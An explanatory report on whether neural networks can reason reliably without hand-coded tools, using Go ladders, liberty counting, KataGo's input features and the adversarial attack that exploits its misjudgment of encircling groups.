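# Whether learned systems can reason robustly without hand-coded tools

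## The question, and the Go and machine learning needed to follow it

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from training a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers in small steps to improve the function's outputs by some measure. The training data may be text, photographs or games that people have produced, or games that the program plays against itself, which is called self-play. Such systems have reached or passed human level at many tasks. Several have also made mistakes on steps that people find easy, such as adding two long numbers, counting the letters in a word, or seeing that some Go stones are one move from capture.

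A researcher who meets such a failure can attribute it to the training and try more or better training, or she can write the missing reasoning herself and attach it to the network as a hand-coded tool. Artificial intelligence researchers have long disagreed about whether people should build knowledge into learning machines at all. The narrower question here is whether training can close these particular gaps or whether somebody has to code the missing step by hand.

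Go supplies the starkest case. The best Go programs play far above the strongest professionals, yet they have misjudged a shape that amateurs learn to handle without much trouble: a large ring of stones closed around some of the opponent's. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit the error, and it won more than 97% of its games against a leading Go program while losing to human amateurs. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, concluded that the networks fail to represent the ring shape even after training on numerous examples in which it decides the outcome. (That is an inference from how the programs play, and one can argue about the word "represent". The blunders themselves are on record.)

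The result is awkward because if training alone produces reliable reasoning anywhere, one would expect it to do so in Go. Tseng and colleagues point out that the programs play far better than people, that an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and that because the game is a contest by nature, a program in training constantly faces an opponent trying to beat it.

### Stones, liberties and a capturing race

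Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 crossing points of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Once placed, a stone stays where it is unless it is captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain (diagonal contact does not count). Each empty point next to a chain is a liberty. A player captures an opposing chain by filling its last liberty, and all its stones come off the board. Most rule sets also forbid a move that recreates an earlier position, since otherwise some captures could repeat for ever. The game ends when both players pass in succession. Under the rules that computer programs mostly use, each player scores one point for every stone they have on the board and every empty point surrounded only by their stones.

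A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in the corner. Three stones bent into an L, away from the edge, have seven liberties rather than eight, because the empty point that touches two of the stones counts only once.

Players also use the term "group" for one or more chains that in practice live or die together. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. Suppose each eye is a single point. An opponent's stone played in either eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because the group still has the other eye. The opponent would have to fill both eyes at once, but players place only one stone per turn. A group with only one eye can be captured if the opponent fills all its outside liberties and then plays in the eye, its last liberty.

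Two neighbouring groups of opposite colours are in a capturing race when neither has two eyes and neither can escape. The group that runs out of liberties first is captured. In the simplest kind of race, the two sides share no liberties and neither has an eye. The table shows two such races, in which Black moves first and every move fills one enemy liberty. Black's remaining liberties are listed before White's.

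| Move | Player | Black 4, White 4 | Black 4, White 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 4, 3 | 4, 4 |
| 2 | White | 3, 3 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | Black | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |
| 4 | White | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | Black | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 6 | White | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 7 | Black | 1, 0: Black captures | 1, 1 |
| 8 | White | | 0, 1: White captures |

If each side has four liberties, whoever moves first wins the race. If Black has four and White has five, Black loses even when moving first, so a sensible player leaves the area alone. A person can work this out by counting instead of playing out the moves, because the player to move wins if he has at least as many liberties as the other. Shared liberties, eyes and the rule against repetition complicate the count, and no theory covers every race, but counting is enough for ordinary ones.

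The procedure for counting is the same whatever the shape of the chain. One starts at any stone, follows the connections, and counts each empty neighbour once. A ring that runs round half the board only takes longer than a compact lump. A person who knows the procedure can apply it to shapes she has never seen. A network that has learned to recognise endangered stones from the shapes common in its own games might agree with the count nearly always but get an unusual shape wrong.

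### How an AlphaZero-style program chooses a move

In chess, programmers got a long way by writing rules of thumb for judging a position. But *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, reports that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for Go, and that programs had to learn from databases of games and later from self-play. The approach that won out was AlphaZero's, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). KataGo, the open-source program that Wang and colleagues attacked, follows the same approach with many refinements. David Wu first released it in 2019.

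The network takes in a board position and gives two outputs. Its policy head assigns a probability to each possible next move, and its value head estimates the chance of winning from the position. A program can play from the policy head alone, without looking ahead.

Normally it does look ahead, by a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each round starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At a position $x$ where it is the program's own turn, the walk goes to the next position $c$ with the highest value of

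$$\bar V(c) + \alpha \, \pi(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

$\bar V(c)$ is the average of the value head's estimates over all the positions the search has explored so far beneath $c$, and $\pi(c)$ is the probability that the policy head gave to the move leading to $c$. $S$ counts the positions in the tree at and below a given point, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns, the walk subtracts the second term and takes the lowest value instead. When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program adds it, runs the network on it, updates the averages along the path, and starts again from the root.

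To illustrate the formula with made-up numbers, suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the search has explored 100 positions beneath the current one. Move A has a policy probability of 0.5, an average value of 0.60 and 79 of those positions, so it scores 0.60 + 0.5 × 10/80, or about 0.66. Move B has a probability of 0.02, an average value of 0.55 and 4 positions, so it scores 0.55 + 0.02 × 10/5 = 0.59. The search therefore explores A next. If the policy head had given B a probability of 0.2, B would have scored 0.95 and the search would have explored it instead. The network's initial probabilities matter a good deal, but a move that keeps leading to low-value positions loses its lead as its average falls.

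After a fixed number of rounds, the program picks a move, usually the one the search explored most. Because the search is selective, it can work well while examining relatively few positions. According to the AlphaZero paper, AlphaZero searched 16,000 positions a second in Go and 80,000 in chess, while Stockfish, the conventional chess program it played, searched 70 million.

The search averages the network's own estimates, except where a line of play reaches the end of the game and the actual result replaces the estimate. If the value head makes the same mistake about every position of a certain kind, the average will contain that mistake too. More search helps once it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly, but those may be many moves ahead.

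The program trains by playing itself, using the search to choose moves for both sides. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the policy head to imitate the search's choices and the value head to predict who won. The search generally plays better than the raw network, so imitating it improves the network, and a better network improves the next search. KataGo's strongest network of mid-2022 was trained on about 57 million self-play games. Wang and colleagues estimate that this training would take at least 15,881 days, or about 43 years, on a single V100, a graphics processor common in machine learning.

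Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines for each move. Wang and colleagues estimated that, without search, the mid-2022 network plays like a weak professional. They estimated that it reaches the level of the world's top 500 players with 8 visits and becomes superhuman at some point above 128. Tseng and colleagues estimated that a network from December 2023 becomes superhuman at about 64 visits.

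These figures are uncertain because they are inferred indirectly, not measured over thousands of games between KataGo and the world champion. The estimates start with a program that won all 20 of its games against four top professionals, then add up rating differences along a chain of programs. This works only if strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats a strong player will also beat weaker ones. The ring-exploiting program is a counterexample, since it beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. The assumption probably holds for ordinary opponents.

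### Three forms of hand-coded tool

People can add hand-coded reasoning to a learned system in three ways. One is an *input feature*, a fact that is computed in advance by ordinary code and supplied to the network along with the raw data. For example, the network in *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) receives eight extra copies of the board. The first marks every stone with one liberty, the second marks every stone with two, and so on up to the eighth, which marks every stone with eight or more. The network therefore doesn't have to learn to count liberties, though it must still learn how to use the counts.

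A *fixed rule* is hand-written code outside the network that overrides it. Wang and colleagues wrote one after finding that KataGo could lose by passing too early. Their rule sets the probability of passing to zero while KataGo has any legal move outside territory that is already completely safe. With the rule in place, the opponent it was meant for lost all 1,000 games. But the rule also created a new weakness. Go has standoffs in which whichever side moves first loses its stones, so the right move is to pass. In some of these, the rule forces the program to play and lose its stones.

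A *callable solver* is a separate program that takes a well-defined problem and returns the answer. For example, a language model might pass a sum to a calculator. In Go, Benson's algorithm finds the stones that are safe even if their owner passes for the rest of the game. To check Black's stones, it starts with all of Black's chains and the regions they enclose. It removes every chain that has fewer than two regions whose empty points are all liberties of that chain, then every region that borders a removed chain, and repeats until nothing changes. The remaining chains are provably safe. The passing rule above relies on this algorithm, so one repair can combine two forms of tool. In that rule, the surrounding code calls the solver, whereas a language model has to choose when to use a calculator and can choose badly.

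By a strict standard, every Go program uses hand-coded tools, because people wrote the rules of the game into the software and designed the tree search, which is a form of explicit reasoning. "Without hand-coded tools" is a matter of degree. AlphaZero has the rules, the search, and a network that sees only the stones and the recent moves. KataGo has more hand-coded tools. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), Wu lists input features for liberties, for regions that are safe in Benson's sense, and for ladders, a kind of forced chase, along with two small rules about the end of the game.

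KataGo made the ring blunder even though it had some help with liberties. Working out who wins the race takes more than knowing a chain's liberties.

Wu also trained a version without these features and rules, and found that they noticeably speed up learning but account for only a small fraction of KataGo's total improvement over earlier programs. This is good evidence about how fast a program gains strength in ordinary play, but it doesn't show how the same features affect play against an opponent looking for a weakness.

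This report distinguishes general machinery, such as a search that would work as well for chess, from reasoning aimed at the specific step the network gets wrong. A liberty counter is fully a hand-coded tool, while tree search is a borderline case.

### Average case and worst case

Average-case performance is how well a system does on the inputs it usually receives. Worst-case robustness is how well it does on inputs, or against opponents, chosen to make it fail. A Go program that wins 999 of 1,000 games against the public has very good average-case performance. But if it lost the other game to a player who has found a trick and can repeat it at will, its worst-case performance is poor, because it would lose nearly every game to that player.

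Researchers had some reason to hope that self-play would deliver both. A program that plays itself for millions of games constantly faces an equal opponent, so it should discover and fix any weakness that is easy to find. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues discuss this hope and a known exception, games with a rock-paper-scissors structure in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Earlier work had suggested that real games such as Go lose this structure at high levels of skill, but the ring attack shows that enough of it remains to matter.

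"Robust" is still vague, and Tseng and colleagues replace it with three tests.

The test called human robustness checks whether a system makes blunders that a person would avoid. Imagine an all-knowing observer who watches the system and may, at any moment, ask a person of ordinary skill to take over some of its decisions. The system is human-robust if there is no moment at which that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as a beginner's urge to capture stones that are already dead. In the ring positions, an amateur can easily avoid the blunder by capturing the few stones inside the ring before the ring itself is captured.

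Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an attacker that beats the system at a chosen rate while using no more computation per move than the system does. Nobody can try every way of training an attacker, so experiments can only establish an upper bound on this amount. A copy of the system wins half its games against the original, so training an attacker to win half the time never requires more computation than training the original did. An attack is interesting when it requires a small fraction of that.

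Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a system's results against an attacker improve as it gets more visits per move. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the system improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the attacker than against the copy, looking ahead does not readily fix the weakness.

A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, it might stop making a mistake at a few thousand visits, even though no amateur would make that mistake at a glance. Human robustness is the most direct test for missing reasoning, because it compares the system with a person who has the reasoning step it may lack. The computational tests are more informative about whether the gap matters in practice.

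### What would count as evidence

Suppose a learned system fails at some step, and its developers train it further on examples of the failure until it handles them. This is weak evidence that training has fixed the failure, since the system may have learned only those examples. Success on cases chosen afterwards would be much better evidence, such as games against a new opponent trained to beat the repaired program, or sums longer than any in the training data. If the system keeps passing as the tests become less like its training data, without a hand-coded tool for that step, then the people who favour training are right about that task. Finding something inside the network that works like the general procedure would be further evidence.

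Learned systems would seem to need hand-coded tools if each round of training fixed the last version of a problem but a slight variation brought it back, while the same network with a small piece of written code attached stopped failing altogether. A fair comparison must give both systems similar amounts of training and computation, and test the worst case as well as the average.

Both kinds of result support narrower conclusions than people are tempted to draw. A failure is evidence only against the training method that was used, and another method might do better. Amateurs learned to deal with rings too, though often because someone explained the danger in a sentence or two, and KataGo doesn't learn from explanations. Repairing one step with a tool doesn't show how many other steps need repair, which is a serious worry in a domain less tidy than a board game.

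## Ladders in Go: a beginner's tactic that networks learned late

In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a chain of stones on every move and the other keeps extending it to escape. The stones zigzag diagonally across the board until something stops them. Beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons. Some programmers have given Go networks the outcome of ladders as an input and others have trained networks without it, so ladders are an unusually good case for comparing the two approaches.

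### The chase, move by move

Go players name a point by its column, lettered A to T without I, and its row, numbered 1 to 19 from the bottom. In this example, White has a stone on D4, and Black has stones on C4, D3, D5 and E3. White's stone has one liberty, at E4, and it is White's turn.

| Move | Player | Point | White's liberties afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | E4 | E5, F4 |
| 2 | Black | F4 | E5 |
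| 3 | White | E5 | E6, F5 |
| 4 | Black | E6 | F5 |
| 5 | White | F5 | F6, G5 |
| 6 | Black | G5 | F6 |
| 7 | White | F6 | F7, G6 |
| 8 | Black | F7 | G6 |

Each extension takes White from one liberty to two, and Black must fill the right one. If Black answered move 1 at E5, White would play F4 and have three liberties, enough to escape. Moves 5 to 8 repeat moves 1 to 4, one line up and one line to the right. On an otherwise empty board, this continues until move 57, when White reaches the edge at T18 and still has only one liberty. Black fills it and captures 30 stones.

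If White already has a stone at Q16, a common move in the opposite corner, the first 44 moves are the same. On move 45 White plays Q15, which connects the fleeing stones to the one at Q16 and gives them three liberties. Players call the stone at Q16 a ladder breaker. Black's chasing stones are now in separate pieces, many with only two liberties, and White can threaten two of them with one move. Misjudging a ladder is therefore a serious mistake for either side, whether Black starts one that fails or White runs from one that works.

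A beginner can read a ladder even 58 moves ahead because there is almost nothing to decide. She learns the repeating step, follows it along the diagonal, and checks what is in the way.

Ordinary code can do the same. It extends White's chain and counts its liberties. If the chain has three or more, it escapes, and if it has one, it is captured. If it has two, the code tries each of Black's replies and repeats. The code must also check whether White can capture one of the chasing stones. The search stays narrow however long the ladder is.

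### Why a network has trouble with it

The best-known Go networks are convolutional. A typical layer computes new numbers for each point from the previous numbers at that point and its eight neighbours, so information travels one line per layer. The stone at Q16 is twelve rows above E4, so it takes at least twelve layers to affect the probability that the network gives to a move at E4.

This limited the first AlphaGo, DeepMind's program of 2015 and 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, 2016) describes a policy network with one layer that reaches two lines in each direction, eleven that reach one line, and a final layer that covers only the point itself, for a total reach of 13 lines. The network could relate E4 to Q16, but not to S18, which is also on the ladder's path but 14 rows away.

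Later networks were deeper. AlphaGo's 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with 20 blocks of two layers each, enough to carry information across the board twice, so distance alone can't explain why such a network would misread a ladder. Part of the explanation may be that partly learning the procedure improves results very little. A network that followed the pattern correctly for 40 moves and then lost track would still get the Q16 ladder wrong. Self-play may also provide few complete examples, because once both sides judge ladders fairly well, the player who would lose the chase doesn't start it.

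Tree search should help because it can play the ladder out, but each round adds only one position to the tree, so the search needs at least 45 rounds down a single line to discover White's escape at Q15. Until then, it relies on the network's estimates of positions in the middle of the chase. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, a forum thread about the open-source program Leela Zero, xela also distinguishes recognising a ladder from reading it out: the policy network may or may not recognise a good ladder immediately, and if it doesn't, the search may have to read about 60 moves.

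### From AlphaGo's ladder reader to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo's programmers gave it code to read ladders. The input to its policy network was a stack of 48 grids, each the size of the board. Most of the features Silver describes follow directly from the rules, such as the colour of each stone, the legality of a move and the number of turns since a stone was played. Liberty counts had separate grids, from one up to eight or more. The exception was a tactical feature that gave the outcome of a ladder search. In the terms used earlier, AlphaGo had a small solver whose answers the network received as input.

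Some evidence already suggested that liberty counts were useful. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), Clark and Storkey trained a small network to predict the moves in a collection of human games. The network predicted 36.77% of moves correctly with all their additions and 35.65% without the liberty counts. The gain is modest, and average accuracy does not measure how often either network blundered.

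AlphaGo Zero had no such features. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the network only the black and white stones, with the recent history of the board, and trained it entirely by self-play. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The paper lists what the program discovered during training, including openings, capturing races, life and death, and territory. Surprisingly, it understood ladders only "much later in training", although people learn them near the beginning. The paper says this in one sentence and gives no error rate, so "understood" could mean anything from usually to always playing ladders correctly.

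Learning ladders late didn't hold AlphaGo Zero back overall. Silver and colleagues trained a larger version of its network for 40 days and matched it against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and architecture but also human games and handcrafted features. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11. The match shows that a program could be the strongest in the world without handcrafted features, but it can't isolate their effect, because Master also differed in its training data.

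### What ELF OpenGo got wrong

Facebook researchers made the first careful measurement when they rebuilt AlphaZero as an open-source program. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained a 20-block network on about 20 million self-play games. An earlier prototype had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. In some of those games its estimated chance of winning fell suddenly, but the professionals couldn't hold on to the advantage. *ELF OpenGo* attributes such drops to various weaknesses and gives ladders as an example.

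Tian and colleagues collected 100 games containing ladders from a server where the prototype had been playing other programs. They took the decisive position from each game and added its rotations and reflections, for a total of 800 positions. At many points during training, they recorded how often the network chose a move associated with misreading the ladder.

The network's ladder play generally improved while the learning rate (the size of the adjustments made in training) stayed fixed, but it got worse and then recovered when the researchers reduced the rate. The network was still making mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 rounds per move generally helped, but some mistakes remained. The researchers concluded that the network never fully mastered ladders.

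They suspect that convolutional networks lack the right inductive bias, meaning a built-in tendency to learn one kind of rule before another, and memorise particular situations instead. The uneven progress fits that suspicion, since a general procedure, once learned, would probably not stop working because the training steps got smaller. But the program's overall strength also varied considerably during training, so the pattern is only suggestive.

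The test set was hard, made up of decisive ladder positions from a program with a known ladder problem, so its error rate is weak evidence about ordinary games. It is closer to a test of human robustness, and a person of ordinary skill could do better on a plain ladder. *ELF OpenGo* is still the standard citation for the flaw. For example, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) repeats it as a known imperfection of AlphaZero-style programs, without a new measurement. The network's design seems to matter, since Ju, Wu and colleagues raised ladder recognition from 59.15% to 80.01% by adding layers that connect distant points directly (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, 2024).

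### Inside Leela Zero

Error rates can't show whether a network has memorised situations or learned something more general. To find out, Haoxing Du studied the internals of one network in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023). She chose Leela Zero, a close copy of AlphaGo Zero, because it has no ladder inputs. Its strongest network has 40 blocks, each producing 256 channels, which are grids of numbers the size of the board.

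Du made 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair had the start of the same ladder, with Black chasing and about to move, but only one had a breaker. Without search, the network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% when there was no breaker and 3.4% when there was one, so it clearly responds to a single distant stone. These figures come from averaged logarithms, and they aren't accuracy scores, because a good player may prefer to move elsewhere even when a ladder works.

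To find where this happens, Du used activation patching. She ran the network on the board without a breaker, but replaced some of its internal numbers with those from the board with one. If $\ell$ is the logarithm of the probability of the ladder move, the effect of a patch is

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{no breaker}}}{\ell_{\text{breaker}} - \ell_{\text{no breaker}}}.$$

A patch that changes nothing scores 0. One that makes the network behave as if the breaker were there scores 100%.

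Replacing channel 118 alone in the first five blocks, which changes only 1,805 numbers, had an effect of 79.9%. On the averages above, that would lower the ladder move from 39.7% to about 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. The signal also appears about as early as it can, because information moves at most two lines per block and, in Du's example, needs at least four blocks to get from the breaker to the ladder.

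This is evidence against the simplest version of the memorisation account, because a network that had stored whole positions would not obviously need one early channel that responds to breakers across many boards. But the method falls well short of the beginner's procedure. When Du moved a black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, channel 118 hardly changed, although the final move probabilities changed completely. The channel seems to respond to something about stones along a diagonal, and other parts of the network must detect whether there is a ladder.

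The network also handles each of the four diagonal directions by a separate mechanism, whereas a person would mentally rotate the same pattern. It judges ladders much less accurately if they start shorter or longer than the two lengths in Du's main set. Longer ones should, if anything, be easier, because less of the chase remains. Du attributes the problem to the training games, where long ladders are rare because players almost never play ladders out. A method fitted to common cases would be expected to do worse on rare ones.

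It is still mostly unclear how channel 118 gets its values. Du identified 154 combinations of block and channel that help form it, but together they account for only about 40% of its effect. Her boards also had the simplest kind of breaker, a single stone in the path, and real games contain more complicated ones.

### The inputs David Wu wrote for KataGo

Wu went back to giving the network the answer. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, he lists 18 grids of input, and half of them hold hand-computed tactical facts:

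| Grids | What they mark |
|---|---|
| 3 | stones with exactly one, two or three liberties |
| 3 | stones that a ladder can capture, now and one and two turns ago |
| 1 | moves that catch the opponent in a ladder |
| 2 | areas of each player that are safe even if the owner keeps passing |

The rest cover the stones, the board's extent, recent moves and moves forbidden by the rule against repetition. KataGo recomputes the ladder grids for every position it gives the network, so the search doesn't have to follow a chase to the edge to determine how it ends. The network still has to learn how much a ladder's outcome matters, because a working ladder may not be worth playing and a stone placed across its path may also serve a second purpose.

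To measure how much the game-specific inputs helped, Wu ran two-day training runs with one component removed each time. The full program reached an Elo rating of 1329. Without the inputs and two small rules about the end of the game, it reached 1168. A lead of 161 points means winning a little over 70% of games. The stripped-down version needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength.

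That is a solid gain, but other improvements helped at least as much. Removing global pooling, a general technique that gives each point a summary of the whole board, reduced training efficiency by a factor of 1.60. Removing the extra training targets for the score and the ownership of each point, which Wu classes as specific to the game, reduced it by a factor of 1.65. Wu removed all the game-specific inputs together, so his figures don't show how much the ladder grids contributed.

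The ablation measures results in ordinary games, so the case that the ladder grids also make KataGo more reliable on ladders needs a separate argument. Code that plays out a forced chase gives the right answer for a plain ladder of any length, in any direction, however rare the shape, which Leela Zero's learned method plainly does not. But a correct input guarantees a correct move only if the network gives it enough weight, and Wu did not test KataGo on a set of difficult ladders like the one Tian and colleagues built. Training two versions of the same network that differ only in whether they receive the four ladder grids, then having an opponent search for ladders that each one misreads, would settle the question.

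Training alone produced the strongest Go players in the world and a network that detects a ladder breaker many lines away, but it still left mistakes that a beginner could correct. None of these projects trained specifically on ladders, so their results don't rule out removing the mistakes that way.

Any reliability the hand-made inputs add is also limited to the cases their author had in mind. KataGo's ladder grids cover chases in which every move threatens immediate capture, but not slow races to fill liberties. Its liberty grids only go up to three, so they do not distinguish a chain with four liberties from one with forty.

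## The Go attack that exploits encircling groups

KataGo has lost slow races to fill liberties against opponents that a beginner could beat. Wang and colleagues built a program solely to beat KataGo, and discovered this weakness, which involves large rings of stones, by watching the program win.

### Training against one fixed opponent

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo, the victim, and trained a second program, the adversary, in games against it, so only the adversary improved, whereas in self-play both sides do. They trained the adversary only on its own moves, because training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo. Between moves, the adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, which anyone with a copy of the program can do.

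The attack modifies the adversary's tree search to use its access to KataGo's network. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent picks moves the way the program itself would. The modified search instead samples a move from KataGo's policy head whenever it is KataGo's turn, so the adversary can plan for the moves KataGo tends to play, including the bad ones. This treats KataGo as if it never looked ahead, which is slightly inaccurate when it does. Simulating KataGo's whole search each time would be more accurate but would multiply the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

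The adversary's network was small, with 6 blocks of 96 channels against KataGo's 40 blocks of 256, and its weights started out random. A random player loses every game to KataGo, so Wang and colleagues started the adversary against a very early KataGo network and moved to a later one each time its win rate passed 50%. Once it could beat the strongest network of mid-2022 playing without search, they gave KataGo 2 visits of search per move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. The adversary could learn even from games it lost, because it also trained on KataGo's extra targets, such as who will own each point.

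The first adversary trained this way won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Wang and colleagues blocked that strategy with the fixed rule on passing and trained a second adversary, which found the attack on encircling groups.

The adversary took time to learn to exploit encircling groups, or rings. An expert on the team reviewed games from different stages of training and saw no consistent plan in the early ones. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary got KataGo to build large groups with few liberties, among many stray stones that were one move from capture. When playing without search, KataGo would fill one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups and then lose both. Most of those groups were not rings, and the trick almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Rings became the main method at about 270 million steps but did not work well against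 search until nearly 500 million.

The finished adversary had trained on about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo needed. Because KataGo searched heavily in the later games, those games took more computation, and the adversary's training used 14.0% as much computation as KataGo's. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much, already won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

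### How a typical game goes

Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail, in which KataGo plays Black at 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opens badly, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human playing Black would also be well ahead.

At move 20 the adversary starts a small group, dead by ordinary standards, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it plays close to the edge, which leaves the centre to KataGo. The expert suspects that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it can ignore many of the adversary's moves there.

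At move 74 the adversary, playing white, begins to use its dead-looking stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, KataGo's black stones join into a ring around a small white group, and the adversary builds a wall around the ring.

Black can still save the ring with a simple move and win the game by a huge margin. The expert thought even someone who had played for only a few months might find that move. KataGo plays elsewhere, White closes the last way out at move 189, and the remaining 109 moves do not change the result.

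KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of such a game and often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less extreme.

The adversary gives up most of the board for one very large capture, so it tends to win or lose by a wide margin. In the sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it wins by 47.5 to 167.5 points and loses four games by at least 127.5 points each.

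The expert also examined ten games that the adversary lost, which might show whether KataGo had detected the danger. In all ten, the adversary had set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but failed to. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but mostly with moves that a player with a big lead might make anyway to finish the game safely. A KataGo win is therefore poor evidence that it evaluated the ring correctly.

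### Results at each level of search

The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. "Patched" means that KataGo had the extra rule about passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | unpatched | 50 | 72% |

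The two versions gave similar results at 4,096 visits, which rules out the possibility that the attack depends on odd behaviour caused by the patch. The last two figures are rough. With 36 wins in 50 games, the true win rate at 10 million visits could easily be 60% or 80%.

Search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. At that rate, KataGo's moves in a typical game would take about a week in total, and it would probably still lose.

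### Amateurs, other programs and Kellin Pelrine

A novice on the research team played the adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Wang and colleagues also put the adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a novice's rank of about 17 kyu. The test was slightly unfair to the adversary, which still planned as if its opponents were KataGo. But it had trouble even with KataGo networks it hadn't trained against, so a better model of its human opponents probably wouldn't have helped much.

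The adversary also played two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program, and the adversary was again planning its moves for a different opponent from the one it faced.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary program's games and then carried out the attack himself with no computer help. His wins are stronger evidence that the weakness is general, because a program could win a few games like this by luck or by some peculiarity of its moves. Pelrine builds a small group for his computer opponent to surround, surrounds the resulting ring, and makes the capture certain before the opponent defends. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide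 the game.

In his game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, the inner group was in place by move 36. By move 95, KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring, so building the ring was not in itself a mistake. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. He beat Leela Zero with 100,000 visits in much the same way.

Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program run by someone outside the project, which was then the strongest available on the server. He later beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost certainly beat anyone. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that other enthusiasts have since used the method against strong programs including Sai and Fine Art.

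So the encircling strategy works against other programs much better than the trained adversary does. Wu found a likely reason when he gave ring positions directly to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero. All three misjudged them badly, as KataGo does. The adversary probably won so few games against the first two because it had learned to steer KataGo into these positions, and other programs tend to play different moves before a ring forms.

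### Wu's explanation: counting round a ring

Wu proposed a mechanism in the same forum discussion in 2023. Convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring points, so a network has to count a long chain's liberties by adding them up along the chain. A natural way to do this, which Wu compares to a game of telephone, is for each stone to pass each neighbour a running total of its own liberties plus the totals received from its other neighbours.

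If $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties next to stone $i$, the message from stone $i$ to its neighbour $j$ is

$$m_{i \to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k \neq j} m_{k \to i},$$

where $k$ runs over the other stones connected to $i$. Leaving out $j$ stops a stone from reporting a neighbour's own liberties back to it. Each stone's estimate for the whole chain is its own liberties plus all the messages it receives.

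Two invented positions show how such a method would behave, though they do not describe what KataGo's network actually computes. Each position has a chain of twelve black stones, numbered 1 to 12, with four liberties, one each at stones 1, 4, 7 and 10. Each liberty touches only one black stone, and white stones occupy all the remaining neighbouring points. The stones form a straight line in the first position and a hollow square, four stones to a side, in the second, where stone 12 also touches stone 1. The table gives the estimate at stone 1 as the messages spread one stone further in each round.

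| Rounds | Line | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 4 | 7 |
| 12 | 4 | 9 |
| 24 | 4 | 17 |
| 36 | 4 | 25 |

On the line, the estimate reaches 4 after nine rounds and stays there, because messages stop when they reach the end. On the ring, stone 1 receives a message about the liberty at stone 7 from both directions in round 6. By round 12, its own liberty has come back to it twice and been counted as new each time. The messages keep circulating, so the total keeps growing. If each round is one layer, a 40-block network has about 80 rounds, enough for a message to circle this small ring more than six times.

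The method also works on a chain that branches, as long as no branch leads back to another. At a fork, a stone adds up what arrives from two branches and sends the total down the third. (The illustration avoids liberties that touch two stones, as in the bent chain of three described earlier. Those would need a local correction on any shape.)

A person counting round a ring remembers where she started. The messages would need an equivalent, such as a label for where each liberty came from or a record of which stretch of the ring they have already covered. Wu expects this to use more of the network's capacity and to be harder to learn, particularly because each layer has its own separately trained weights, so the network can't repeat one good step.

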